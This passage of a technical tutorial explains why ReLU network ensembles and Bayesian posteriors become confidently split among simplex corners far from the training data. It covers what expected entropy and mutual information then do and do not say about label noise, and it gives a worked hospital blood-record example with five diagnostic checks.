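Temperature scaling left all four figures at 98.4% or higher. On CIFAR-10, last-layer Laplace gave practically every noise input a lower confidence than the real test images. On MNIST, it gave noise the higher confidence in about nine out of ten comparisons. Because the MNIST average was 99.9%, at most one member in 500 could give the leading class a probability below 50%, so practically the whole last-layer posterior was in one corner of the simplex.

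The choice of prior variance partly explains the good results. A larger prior variance makes the Laplace posterior wider and lowers confidence far from the data. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the variance with a criterion that rewarded both accurate probabilities on validation data and high entropy on uniform noise, and the far test inputs were scaled-up noise of the same kind. The experiment therefore shows that a last-layer posterior can have low averaged confidence far away, but not that one tuned only on ordinary data would. Mean confidence also fell on ordinary data, from 97.1% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10 test images and from 99.9% to 79.4% on a two-class version of MNIST.

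"Overconfidence" in the paper's title refers to the average. In the two-class example, the average far from the training data is 0.69 because 69% of members give the first class a probability near 1 and 31% give it a probability near 0. As in the blood example, averaging lowers the reported confidence without making any member less certain.

The CIFAR-10 figure, which comes from 100 sampled networks, fits this picture well. If each network were completely certain of a class picked at random from the ten, the fullest corner would hold about 15 of the 100 networks on average, and the averaged confidence would be about 15%. For CIFAR-100, with a hundred corners, the same calculation gives about 4%. The reported values are 17.4% and 5.9%. Uncertain networks could also produce low averages, and Kristiadi and colleagues did not report the entropies of individual networks. But at 2,000 times the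 original pixel values, the more likely explanation is that the individual networks are certain, but of many different classes.

### Why the scores stop changing

In the limit, every score depends only on the weights of the corners, so it no longer changes with distance. Ulmer and Cinà (2021) reached the same conclusion in a different way in *Know Your Limits*. Because a single measurement in hospital data may drift outside its usual range, they increased one feature and held the others fixed. They proved that, as this feature grows, each of four common scores converges to a fixed value for any finite set of ReLU networks, whether an ensemble or samples from an approximate posterior.

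The values follow from the mixture of corners, although the theorem does not give them. The last column shows them for the weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 from the blood example.

| Score | Limit | Blood example |
|---|---|---|
| Highest averaged probability | largest q_k | 0.4 |
| Variance across members, averaged over classes | Σ q_k(1 − q_k) / K | 0.213 |
| Entropy of the average | H(q) | 1.055 |
| Mutual information | H(q) | 1.055 |

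Ulmer and Cinà assume that no entry of the matrix V is zero in any member's final region, so every logit goes to plus or minus infinity. They argue that the gradient of each score with respect to the input goes to zero. For the corner limit, they also assume that no two classes have the same slope along the growing feature.

The assumption about zeros would be better stated as an assumption that one class has a unique largest slope. A slope of zero does no harm if another class meets that condition, and the absence of zeros does not guarantee that any class does. Suppose the logits of two classes are x + y and x − y, and x grows. Both logits go to infinity, but the probabilities still depend on y, so the gradient does not vanish. The scores still settle along the ray because y is fixed there. However, they need not settle at the value for a corner, because the two classes tie for the largest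 slope.

On a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents, Ulmer and Cinà found large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty for a single network, an ordinary ensemble, and a method that switches off random units at test time and treats each pass as an ensemble member. These areas were less uniform for an ensemble trained to encourage differences among its members. The gradient of the uncertainty stayed large along decision boundaries, where two classes have nearly equal logits. A point travelling parallel to one axis usually moves away from such a boundary eventually.

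Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these scores cannot reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs. This seems too strong if it is meant to follow from the constancy alone. A constant score cannot distinguish an input at δ = 100 from one at δ = 1000, but detection only requires that the constant differ from the usual score near the data. For CIFAR-10, the last-layer posterior's confidence is nearly constant far away, and low enough to separate noise from test images almost perfectly. For MNIST, the constant is as high as the confidence on a clear digit, and detection fails. Ulmer and Cinà allow that detection could succeed when the members are diverse, but they leave open how the fixed level depends on diversity. In the limit, the level is H(q), which depends on how evenly the members divide among the corners and not on how much their logits differ otherwise.

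### Several corners or one

When several corners have substantial weight, the scores resemble those of the split set, and the high mutual information shows the model's ignorance. When nearly all the members are at the same corner, the expected entropy and the mutual information are both near zero, as they are for an ordinary patient whom every member diagnoses correctly and confidently.

Softmax maps members to the same corner when the slopes of their logit differences have the same sign, even as their logits move further apart. For example, if two members have slopes 0.4 and 0.6, their logit differences are 0.2 apart at δ = 1, and their probabilities are 0.60 and 0.65. At δ = 10 the gap between the logit differences has grown to 2, but the probabilities are 0.982 and 0.998. At δ = 100 the gap is 20, and the probabilities agree to about 17 decimal places.

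Heiss and colleagues describe how this arises from data. Suppose label A becomes clearly more common in the training set as inputs move in some direction v. In an ensemble of linear logistic regressions, every member's logit for A should rise along v, and both kinds of uncertainty should vanish far from the training data. Their trained networks behaved similarly on synthetic data. Without correction, the spread of the logits grew with distance from the training data, while the spread of the probabilities shrank.

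They do not think low uncertainty along v is necessarily wrong, since the trend may continue, as with the overheated electronic components, but they think some doubt should remain. They would normally expect more epistemic uncertainty for an input equally far away at right angles to v. The rule that uncertainty should grow with distance comes from regression, and they suggest that it suits the spread of the logits better than the spread of the probabilities. The members may therefore have good evidence along the ray where they all agree, but the two zeros would be the same if they did not.

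In the two-class Gaussian model, the ratio m/s determines how much of the posterior is in each corner. The table gives the limits for several ratios and the chance that five independent members all end up in the same corner.

| m/s | Weights of the two corners | Limit of the mutual information | Five members share a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 50% | 0.69 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 69%, 31% | 0.62 | 16% |
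| 1 | 84%, 16% | 0.44 | 42% |
| 2 | 97.7%, 2.3% | 0.11 | 89% |
| 3 | 99.9%, 0.1% | 0.01 | 99% |

The change from several corners to one is gradual, and a mean slope of only two or three standard deviations is enough to make the mutual information small. The last column shows that small ensembles can miss a corner. Even at a ratio of 0.5, where almost a third of the posterior is in the second corner, one in six five-member ensembles would miss one of the corners.

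Members of a real ensemble may also share a corner because they normally train on the same data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that their disagreement then comes only from randomness in the training procedure. If every random start leads to a positive slope, all members go to the same corner, and the ensemble does not reflect the possibility that a different sample of patients would have produced a negative slope.

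*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports agreement of this kind in graph neural networks, which make predictions about nodes in a network of connections. Independently trained members converged to very similar functions, which the paper calls "epistemic collapse". The members still agreed when the researchers shifted the inputs and the errors grew. Under that shift, the ensemble improved the negative log-likelihood, a standard measure of how well predicted probabilities fit the outcomes, by less than 3%. These experiments don't test the corner limit, because they did not follow ReLU networks along a ray, but they are evidence that members can agree too much on unfamiliar inputs.

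Bhandari, Pidstrigach and Reich (2023) make a more direct comparison in *Affine Invariant Ensemble Transform Methods to Improve Predictive Uncertainty in Neural Networks*. They trained small ReLU networks on a two-class problem in the plane and plotted the averaged confidence against the distance to the nearest training point. An ensemble of five networks remained highly confident far away, almost like a single network. They then kept the hidden layers of one trained network and sampled only its last layer, using a Laplace approximation, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that uses gradients) and two samplers of their own. With all four methods, confidence fell with distance and then levelled off.

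Both outcomes fit the corner limit. The five networks mostly shared a corner at each far point, while the last-layer samples divided between two. The comparison doesn't establish that last-layer sampling is generally better at showing ignorance. Bhandari and colleagues used at least 200 samples for their own methods and for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but only five networks in the ensemble. They found that using more samples moved the region of high confidence closer to the data. The width of their last-layer prior also affects how many slopes change sign. In Kristiadi and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the last-layer posterior was almost entirely at one corner.

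Such failures can occur even without crude approximations, because the exact posterior may not spread over several corners. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, studied infinitely wide networks, for which exact inference is possible, and finite networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Proper inference did not guarantee good detection of out-of-distribution inputs in either case. A fuller paper on the same question, *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021), traces the result to the prior over functions, which the architecture and the prior over weights together determine. If that prior allows so few functions that the data single out one of them, the exact posterior has no epistemic uncertainty anywhere. With a broader prior, the same data may not determine the sign of a slope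 far away, and the members then divide between corners.

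## Step three: decide what mass at the corners says about label noise

Far from the training data, the members divide among the corners and the expected entropy is practically zero. If a hospital took this as proof that labels there have no noise, it could confirm the disease in one patient with blood values in that region and then treat all later ones without testing them, which it should not do without a good reason.

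### Which posterior is more ignorant?

Wimmer and colleagues take the literal reading seriously. They compare two posteriors for a two-class problem. One spreads evenly over all probabilities from 0 to 1, which is the usual way to represent complete ignorance. The other puts half its mass on 0 and half on 1. Someone who held the second posterior would know that the label is not random, and this is a substantial piece of knowledge. Wimmer and colleagues therefore think it should count as less epistemic uncertainty than the uniform posterior. Mutual information ranks the two the other way round, for any number of classes (values in nats):

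| Classes | Uniform over the simplex | Even split over the corners |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 2.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.42 | 6.91 |

The corner values are ln K. Under the uniform posterior, the expected entropy is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K. Subtracting this from ln K gives the values in the middle column, which never exceed 0.423.

Under the corner posterior, a single observed label would reveal the whole probability vector, so the mutual information between the label and the vector is as high as possible. Wimmer and colleagues don't dispute this arithmetic. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses and is a poor measure of ignorance.

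Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in the ICLR Blogposts article *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, use the same two-corner posterior to show that researchers have no agreed definition of epistemic uncertainty. If it is disagreement between plausible models, it is at its maximum here. If it is the number of models still plausible, it is close to zero, because only two are left. Other researchers define it by how little training data lies near the input, which can't be determined from the two corners alone. Kirchhof and colleagues consider all three definitions well grounded. In *Position* (2025), a paper about chatbots and similar agents, Kirchhof and two co-authors accept that numerical scores of this kind have been useful for classification.

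The low ranking of the corner posterior conflicts with two properties that Wimmer and colleagues say any measure of epistemic uncertainty should have. The uniform posterior should get the highest value, and the value should never fall when a posterior spreads out around the same average. The corner posterior is such a spread of the uniform posterior. We can produce it by drawing a probability vector from the uniform posterior, drawing a label from that vector, and moving to the label's corner. The corners reached from any one vector average out to that vector. A measure with both properties must therefore give the two posteriors the same value, and if spreading has to raise the value strictly, no measure can have both.

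Mutual information obeys the spreading rule because entropy is concave. Wimmer and colleagues list it as a violation, but the rule applies only to posteriors with the same average, and the two in their example have averages of 0.7 and 0.5.

The uniform posterior also implies a belief about label noise. Under it, two patients with identical blood values have the same label with probability 2/(K + 1), which is 67% for two classes and 50% for three, but only 0.2% for a thousand. So with many classes, a posterior meant to express ignorance implies a firm belief that labels are very noisy. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) shows the same thing with a different calculation. If one starts with a uniform distribution over the probabilities of 100 classes and then sees one label, the expected probability of that label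 is only 2/101, or about 2%.

### How the members got to the corners

Heiss and colleagues accept that, in theory, a posterior at the corners implies certainty that there is no label noise. But they argue in two appendix remarks that in ReLU networks, both ensembles and Bayesian, such posteriors usually arise because the logits extrapolate almost linearly. Mass at the corners then normally indicates distance from the training data and is not reliable evidence about noise.

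The two groups partly address different questions. Wimmer and colleagues treat a posterior as a belief and ask how a score should rank it. Heiss and colleagues ask whether anyone has reason to hold the belief that a ReLU network's posterior represents at an input far from the training data. It is possible both that mutual information is a poor measure of ignorance and that the estimate of zero label noise is worthless.

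Heiss and colleagues propose treating every mutual information above that of the uniform posterior as high in practice, with little distinction among higher values. The blood example's 0.946 nats exceeds the threshold of 0.27, so it counts as high. They think the rule also suits a trustworthy posterior that is intentionally concentrated at the corners "for some exotic reason". With such a posterior, one may believe that the label is free of noise, but the members still disagree about what the label is. The exception therefore applies to the aleatoric score, while the epistemic score still counts as high.

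The threshold is fairly low. With two classes, if one of twenty fully certain members disagrees with the rest, the score is already 0.199 nats. With a thousand classes, members that split 80 to 20 between two corners score 0.50, above the threshold of 0.42, although they all rule out the other 998 classes. A "high" score therefore means that the members disagree substantially, but not that they have no information about the class. A score below the threshold is not reassuring either, since a two-class posterior spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 scores only 0.03.

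### The corners before any data

The following theoretical argument shows that mass sits at the corners even before training. If that mass reflected evidence about label noise, it should appear only after training.

Take a two-class ReLU network without bias constants. Multiplying its input by δ multiplies its logits by δ. Now draw its weights from a Gaussian prior. If the network is very wide, the difference z between the two logits is Gaussian too. Let its standard deviation be 1 at the patient's true values, so that it is δ at δ times those values. For one setting of the weights, two patients with identical values get different labels with probability 2σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). Averaging this over the prior gives:

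| δ | Prior probability that two identical patients have different labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.8% |

Before we see any patient data, the prior implies that labels are almost noise-free when inputs are a hundred times their usual values. Bias terms change the percentages near the origin but not the trend far from it.

A modeller can produce the same effect deliberately by widening the prior on the weights. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) shows that in ReLU networks without bias constants, a wider prior only rescales the logits, which makes the softmax outputs more confident. Moving the input outward rescales the logits in the same way. At δ = 10 the network therefore has, without anyone choosing it, the prior that a modeller would use to express a belief in very clean labels.

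Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, use the same probability of two differing labels to work out how much noise a prior implies. When the latent scores behind the two class probabilities have variance 1,000, that probability is about 2%. They argue that common priors imply too much noise for image collections with carefully checked labels, such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Far from the data, the same prior can imply too little noise, because a ReLU network's prior variance grows with the square of the distance. A variance of 1,000 at the training data would become 100,000 at ten times the distance, and the 2% would become 0.2%.

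### Labels that are wrong three times in ten

Training could in principle correct the prior, since the data may contain plenty of evidence of noise. A second argument, also based on a calculation rather than a trained network, concerns whether that evidence affects predictions at inputs far from the training data.

Suppose patients have disease B if a standardised blood value x is positive and disease C otherwise, but clerks record the wrong disease in 30% of cases. For any positive x, however large, the recorded label is B with probability 0.7, and the label noise is 0.61 nats. The training data include 1,000 patients with x spread evenly between 1 and 3.

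In that range, a constant logit difference of about 0.85 fits the labels best. But 1,000 noisy labels don't determine the slope exactly. Assume that the network's last straight piece begins at x = 1 and that the prior on its level and slope is flat. The usual approximation for logistic regression then gives the slope a posterior standard deviation of

1 / √(1000 × 0.21 × 1/3) ≈ 0.12,

where 0.21 is 0.7 × 0.3 and 1/3 is the variance of x in the data. If we centre the posterior on the true values, integrating numerically gives the following, with entropies in nats:

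| x | True probability of B | Averaged prediction for B | True noise | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

The model estimates the noise correctly where it has data. But at x = 200, only about one member in ten gives B a probability between 5% and 95%, and the expected entropy is about a tenth of the true noise. A prior that favours flat continuations would narrow the range of slopes and shift this decline in entropy to larger x.

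Label noise near the training data need not continue far away from it. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example in which all training inputs are at X = 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. At X = 1 every label is the same, and a single hidden coin toss determines which label it is. The training data contain no information about that toss, so the correct posterior at X = 1 puts half its mass on each corner, however much training data there is. The expected entropy under this posterior is zero, which is also correct because the labels at X = 1 have no noise.

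At x = 200 the clerks' registry produces nearly the same scores as Young's construction, yet its labels are noisy and Young's are not. One can express this with Bayes' rule. The odds that labels at a far input are noisy, after seeing the members in the corners, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(corners | noisy labels there) / P(corners | noise-free labels there).

No training labels come from the far region, and the ReLU networks in the posterior go to the corners there whether or not the labels would be noisy. The likelihood ratio between noise and no noise is therefore close to 1, so someone who thought noise as likely as not should still think so. The modeller has to learn about noise at that input from another source.

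The two cases also suggest which data to collect. In Young's construction, one label from X = 1 settles a question that no number of labels from X = 0 can settle. In the registry, reducing the standard deviation of the logit difference at x = 200 to 1 would take roughly 560,000 more patients with x between 1 and 3, or about five labelled patients at x = 200. High mutual information is useful here as a sign that labels at this input would be informative. More generally, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) find in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that such scores can be poor estimates of what people take them to measure and still help in choosing data.

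Experiments on ordinary inputs are consistent with the two arguments. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers on between 1% and 100% of two image collections. The true label noise doesn't depend on the size of the training set, but the expected entropy fell as the set grew in three of four combinations of dataset and method. They also trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them random polygons. The polygons raised almost only the epistemic score under a Laplace approximation, but raised both the epistemic and aleatoric scores under an ensemble. Heiss and colleagues found that with more training data, the estimated noise rose on some text datasets and fell on others. None of these tests followed inputs far along a ray, so they give only indirect reason to distrust an estimate of zero noise there.

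### When the zero could be right

The simplest justification is that the modeller knows the labels are deterministic, for instance because a fixed formula computes each label from the input. If the members are then split over several corners, that is a reasonable way to represent uncertainty about which single label is correct.

Mass at the corners is weaker evidence of low label noise if the dataset was curated. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) models curation as having several people label each image and keeping the image only if they all agree. Suppose each labeller independently chooses B with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.3. Three labellers agree 37% of the time, and 93% of those agreements are on B. Ten labellers agree only 2.8% of the time, but 99.98% of those agreements are on B. The labels in the final dataset then look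 almost deterministic, even though a single labeller would choose C 30% of the time.

Aitchison tested the idea using the "cold posterior" effect, in which Bayesian networks often predict better if one sharpens the posterior by raising it to a power above 1. Unanimous labels are stronger evidence than the usual likelihood assumes, so sharpening should help most on curated data. On galaxy images, sharpening helped much more with the 12,500 images on which labellers agreed most than with 12,500 random ones. These results are not decisive, because Kapoor and colleagues attribute much of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image). *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) also points out that real datasets often tolerate some disagreement between labellers.

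Even perfect curation would justify certainty only for inputs like those that passed the vote, and nobody voted on the patient with the garbled blood values. Kapoor and colleagues make this distinction explicitly. In regression, a modeller can state a belief about noise by setting the noise variance. The usual softmax likelihood has no such setting, so people use the same Bayesian network whether or not they think the labels are clean. Kapoor and colleagues add one either by counting each training label several times, which sharpens the likelihood, or by using a Dirichlet prior that deliberately favours the corners. In their example with 100 classes, counting each label a hundred times raises the expected probability of the observed label from 2% to 50.5%, and a suitable Dirichlet prior has the same effect. But they apply the prior only at the training inputs, and say they would not want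 to enforce low noise "everywhere in the input space".

A trend that continues can also justify certainty, as with the electronic component at 500 °C. But that example is convincing because we know about heat and electronics, and the network does not have that prior knowledge. A trend also supports certainty about only one label, so it can justify a posterior in a single corner. When members divide among several corners, they extrapolate different trends.

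### Inputs without a right answer

Wang and Aitchison (2021), in *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*, take nearly the opposite view to the literal reading. They consider someone who has to label a photograph of a radio as either a cat or a dog. Knowing more about radios would not help, and the only reasonable response is to pick at random. Different labellers then give different answers, so the label noise is as high as it can be.

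In their model, S labellers fail to agree with probability

1 − (p₁^S + … + p_K^S).

The probability that the labellers disagree is largest at the centre of the simplex and zero at a corner. For ten labellers and three classes, it is 99.995% at the centre. A member in a corner therefore predicts unanimity about an input on which Wang and Aitchison expect almost certain disagreement. Their own network, trained on two interlocking crescents of points, was also very certain everywhere except in a narrow band around the decision boundary. It gave distant points a high probability of having no proper label only after Wang and Aitchison added examples of such points to the training data. The network's low estimate of label noise at distant points came from the way it extrapolates, and the later high estimate came from the added examples.

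Their argument covers inputs that fit none of the classes, but the patient in the blood example has one of the three diseases, and the label noise depends on how the strange values arose. If all such records come from the laboratory's unit error, the patients are ordinary patients whose numbers are ten times too large, and their label noise is the same as at the correct values. If the values are real, the patients may be so ill that the diagnosis is obvious. If somebody entered data from a different species, the question may have no answer. The network receives the same numbers in all three cases and gives the same output.

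Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, argue that one should separately assess whether an input belongs to the model's domain, because all members of an ensemble can extrapolate confidently and wrongly, leaving both entropy scores low. The scores should therefore be accompanied by a statement of the input's origin or its distance from the training data.

### How to word the result

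Kirchhof and colleagues advise anyone who uses the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to say exactly what they mean by them. For the blood example, a report could read:

> The five networks each give one disease a probability of 0.98 but disagree about which. Mutual information is 0.95 nats, above the 0.27 of a uniform distribution over the simplex, so we treat epistemic uncertainty as high. The patient's values lie far outside the training data, where ReLU networks tend to give near-certain outputs whether or not labels are noisy. We therefore do not treat the low expected entropy (0.11 nats) as evidence of low label noise, and we have no estimate of the label noise at this input.

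If all the members had chosen disease B, both scores would be low and the wording would have to change:

> All five networks give disease B a probability of 0.98. The patient's values lie far outside the training data, and we know of no medical reason why the trend should continue this far. We therefore do not treat the networks' agreement as confirmation of the diagnosis.

If there is such a reason, the report should state it and cite the evidence, so that a doctor can judge it independently of the network.

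## Step four: check whether a real model and input show the pattern

The reasons for distrusting a low noise estimate apply when the members reached the corners by extrapolating linearly away from the training data. Anyone with the model can check whether this happened at a particular input. The check is worth doing because unfamiliar inputs often make the members less certain than usual.

### Five checks

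Suppose the hospital still has the five networks and the blood record with the wrong units. It can do the following:

1. Tabulate or plot every member's probability vector, not only the average.
2. List the members' entropies.
3. Multiply the record by several factors and recompute the expected entropy and the mutual information.
4. Repeat this with another activation function or prior.
5. Compare the spread of the members' logits with the spread of their probabilities.

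With three classes, the vectors fit in a small table or on a triangle. With a thousand classes, listing each member's most probable class and its probability is usually enough. If the members give similar, spread-out vectors, those vectors are not in the corners, and a low noise estimate is not the problem.

The individual entropies matter because different sets of members can have the same average. In the blood example, each member has an entropy of 0.112 nats. Four members with zero entropy and one that gives two diseases probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 would also average 0.112, but all the entropy would come from one network. The hospital should also compute the entropies for ordinary held-out patients. If they are also around 0.1, low entropy is normal for this model, and the hospital can check that confidence against those patients' actual labels.

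For the scaling check, we assume that each member's most probable disease leads the other two by the same margin in logits, and that this margin grows linearly with the scaling factor. A factor of 1 leaves the record as it arrived, and a factor of 0.1 restores the correct units.

| Factor | Lead of the favourite logit | Expected entropy | Total | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 0.03 |
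| 0.5 | 2.34 | 0.56 | 1.07 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 4.59 | 0.11 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 9.09 | 0.002 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The lead grows by 4.5 per unit of the factor throughout, so these members are in a linear region. The expected entropy falls without any new data, while the members still disagree. This is the corner pattern, so the hospital should not treat the 0.11 as evidence of clean labels. If the mutual information also fell to zero, the members would all be at the same corner. An expected entropy that levels off well above zero suggests either tied slopes or bounded logits, as with tanh units. If it rises, the members are becoming less certain with distance, at least over the range tested.

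The ray should match the suspected error. If only one measurement is wrong, the hospital should change that one and hold the others fixed. Photographs have a limited range of pixel values, so they cannot follow a ray indefinitely. One can increase blur or noise in steps instead, but the straight-line theory does not cover such a series.

Changing the activation or the prior tests whether the data determine the noise estimate. If a tanh version predicts held-out patients equally well but gives the strange record an expected entropy of 0.8, the training data don't determine the estimate. Agreement between the two versions is weaker evidence, because both may extrapolate badly, so replacing ReLU with a similar activation such as GELU would be a poor test. Training new networks takes a lot of compute, but with a last-layer Laplace approximation one can vary the prior variance without retraining.

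The last check is necessary because probabilities near 0 or 1 can hide disagreement between members. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) uses the fact that if class k has average probability μ_k, the variance of its probability across members is at most μ_k(1 − μ_k). This bound goes to zero as μ_k approaches 0 or 1, however much the logits differ. For example, suppose five members put disease B ahead of its only rival by 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 logits. The standard deviation of these leads is about 30, but that of the probabilities is only 0.003. The check should use differences between logits, since only these affect the prediction.

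| Spread of logit differences | Spread of probabilities | Likely situation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Members divide among corners |
| Large | Small | Members share a corner |
| Small | Large | The input is near a decision boundary |
| Small | Small | Members compute nearly the same function here |

"Large" and "small" are relative to ordinary held-out inputs. Near a decision boundary, a standard deviation of 1 in the logit difference already produces a standard deviation of about 0.2 in the probabilities.

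Toure and Stephens also split the mutual information into approximate contributions from each class, equal to the variance of p_k divided by 2μ_k. In the blood example, if we divide by five when computing the variances, A contributes 0.37 and B and C contribute 0.28 each, for a sum of 0.94, close to the exact 0.95. But the approximation can fail badly when members are in the corners. A corner with weight q contributes (1 − q)/2, so the sum depends only on how many corners have members in them. Two corners with weights of 99% and 1% give 0.5, although the mutual information is only 0.056. Toure and Stephens provide a skewness measure for detecting such errors, and treat the approximation as unreliable when the measure is above 0.3. For disease A, the skewness measure is about 0.95.

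### What ordinary unfamiliar images do

Hein and colleagues tested their networks on unfamiliar images without scaling the images up. The table gives the average probability of the most likely class for single, ordinarily trained networks.

| Test images | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own test set | 0.991 | 0.949 |
| Other image collections | 0.492 to 0.821 | 0.738 to 0.800 |
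| Smoothed noise | 0.463 | 0.825 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.800 on the house numbers of SVHN. This is too high for a network that has no class for house numbers, but clearly lower than the 0.949 on its own test images. A prediction with a top probability of 0.80 has an entropy of at least 0.50 nats, and one with 0.949 has at least 0.20. For the adversarial noise, Hein and colleagues started from noise images and searched nearby for the pixel values that gave the highest confidence. Regions of near-certainty therefore exist within the normal pixel range, but most unfamiliar photographs do not fall in them.

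Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose a general rule for this behaviour. As inputs become less like the training data, predictions tend towards the optimal constant solution, which is the best single answer the network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier trained in the usual way, this is the vector of class frequencies in the training set. With ten equally common classes, it is the centre of the simplex.

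Kang and colleagues tested the rule on eight datasets of images and text, with convolutional networks and transformers. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training set. They then measured the distance between the network's predictions and the constant solution. Across the datasets, the predictions moved closer to the constant as the test sets became easier to distinguish from the training data. The text result is weaker evidence than the others, because they kept only misclassified reviews in the unfamiliar set, and networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong.

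Their explanation is that the signal from an unfamiliar image shrinks as it passes through the network. After training, a layer's weight matrix responds strongly to only a few directions, and the features of training images lie mostly along them. The features of an unfamiliar image lie more outside these directions, so multiplying them by the weights gives a smaller result. The signal keeps shrinking over the later layers until the bias constants largely determine the output.

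Kang and colleagues checked each part of this account on rotated digits and noisy CIFAR-10 images. In the later layers, the signal shrank as the rotation or noise increased, and less of it lay along the strong directions of the weights. When they set the signal reaching the last layers to zero, the output was close to the constant solution. The pattern was similar in a larger ImageNet network, and in smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

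They also proved a version of the shrinkage for deep ReLU networks. This is compatible with the scaling theorem because their theory restricts inputs to a ball of fixed radius, while the scaling theorem lets them move outward forever. Both effects can occur in the same network. In a two-class network without bias constants, for example, doubling the input doubles the logits. If an unfamiliar image has a logit difference of only 0.1, its prediction starts near the centre of the simplex, but multiplying its pixels by about 69 moves the prediction close to a corner, at 99.9% confidence. A familiar image with a difference of 5 reaches the same confidence with a factor of about 1.4.

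The noise estimate can therefore be too high as well as too low. One of the test sets contains sketches of objects that the network learned to classify from photographs. People would mostly agree on what a sketch of a dog shows, so its label has little noise. But if every member of an ensemble reverted to the class frequencies, the expected entropy would be nearly the maximum. The mutual information would be close to zero, because the members would all give the same vector. Kang and colleagues studied single networks, so this claim about ensembles is an inference, not one of their results.

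A blood record with no extreme values could have the same effect. If each measurement is within its normal range but the combination is new, the members may return the frequencies of the three diseases. The hospital would then see high label noise when it should see a lack of knowledge about such records.

Kang and colleagues report exceptions to their rule. Adversarial changes to digits increased the internal signal and moved predictions away from the constant. In a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, blur moved predictions toward the constant, as expected, but speckled "impulse" noise did not. The network predicted higher ages for noisier photographs, and Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

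Natural images can be exceptions too. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained a standard network on 500 MNIST digits, then showed it handwritten characters from other alphabets. In about 85% of comparisons, the foreign character had lower entropy than the digit. One can't know in advance whether a kind of unfamiliar input will raise or lower the noise estimate, so one has to look at the members.

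A network's loss function also affects what the network does when it reverts to its constant solution. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict rewards of +1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, naming any class earns −3.5 on average, so a network that has reverted declines. These networks declined more often as images became less familiar. Standard classifiers never declined, because declining is never the correct label in their training data.

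### Whether exact inference would help

Even exact Bayesian inference does not guarantee high disagreement where data are missing, and *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* shows how much depends on the architecture. An infinitely wide Bayesian network with suitable Gaussian priors is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. For regression with Gaussian noise, the posterior variance of the function at a new input x* has an exact formula:

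variance = k(x*, x*) − Σ β_i(x*) k(x*, x_i).

The term k(x*, x*) is the prior variance at x*, and the sum is the reduction due to the training points x_i, with weights β_i that depend on the data and on x*. The widely used RBF kernel equals exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²), where l is a length scale. Its prior variance is the same everywhere, and a training point reduces it only nearby, so uncertainty is low near the data and high elsewhere. With the kernel of a ReLU network, however, the prior variance grows with the size of the input and the covariance depends on the angle between inputs, so the reduction does not track distance from the data.

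D'Angelo and Henning compared an RBF kernel with a ReLU network on 20 training points in two clusters on a plane. The RBF kernel's uncertainty followed the clusters, and the ReLU network's did not. With training points on two concentric rings, the ReLU network was not highly uncertain in the empty centre or in the gap between the rings. The researchers then sampled the posteriors of finite networks by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and found similar patterns even at moderate widths.

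A classification version of the experiment, where exact inference is impossible, used a ReLU network with only five hidden units. The sampled networks agreed in both logits and probabilities in regions without training data. So when both spreads are small in the fifth check, the model may simply be unable to represent uncertainty at that input.

However, results from two-dimensional plots do not carry over well to images. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes to separate pairs of MNIST digits, then used the posterior's standard deviation to detect pictures of clothing. They measured success by the AUROC, which is the probability that a random unfamiliar input has a higher standard deviation than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. The ReLU kernel reached 0.995, and the RBF kernel reached between 0.893 and 0.990, depending on its length scale. D'Angelo and Henning suggest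 that straight-line distance between pixel values is a poor measure of similarity between images.

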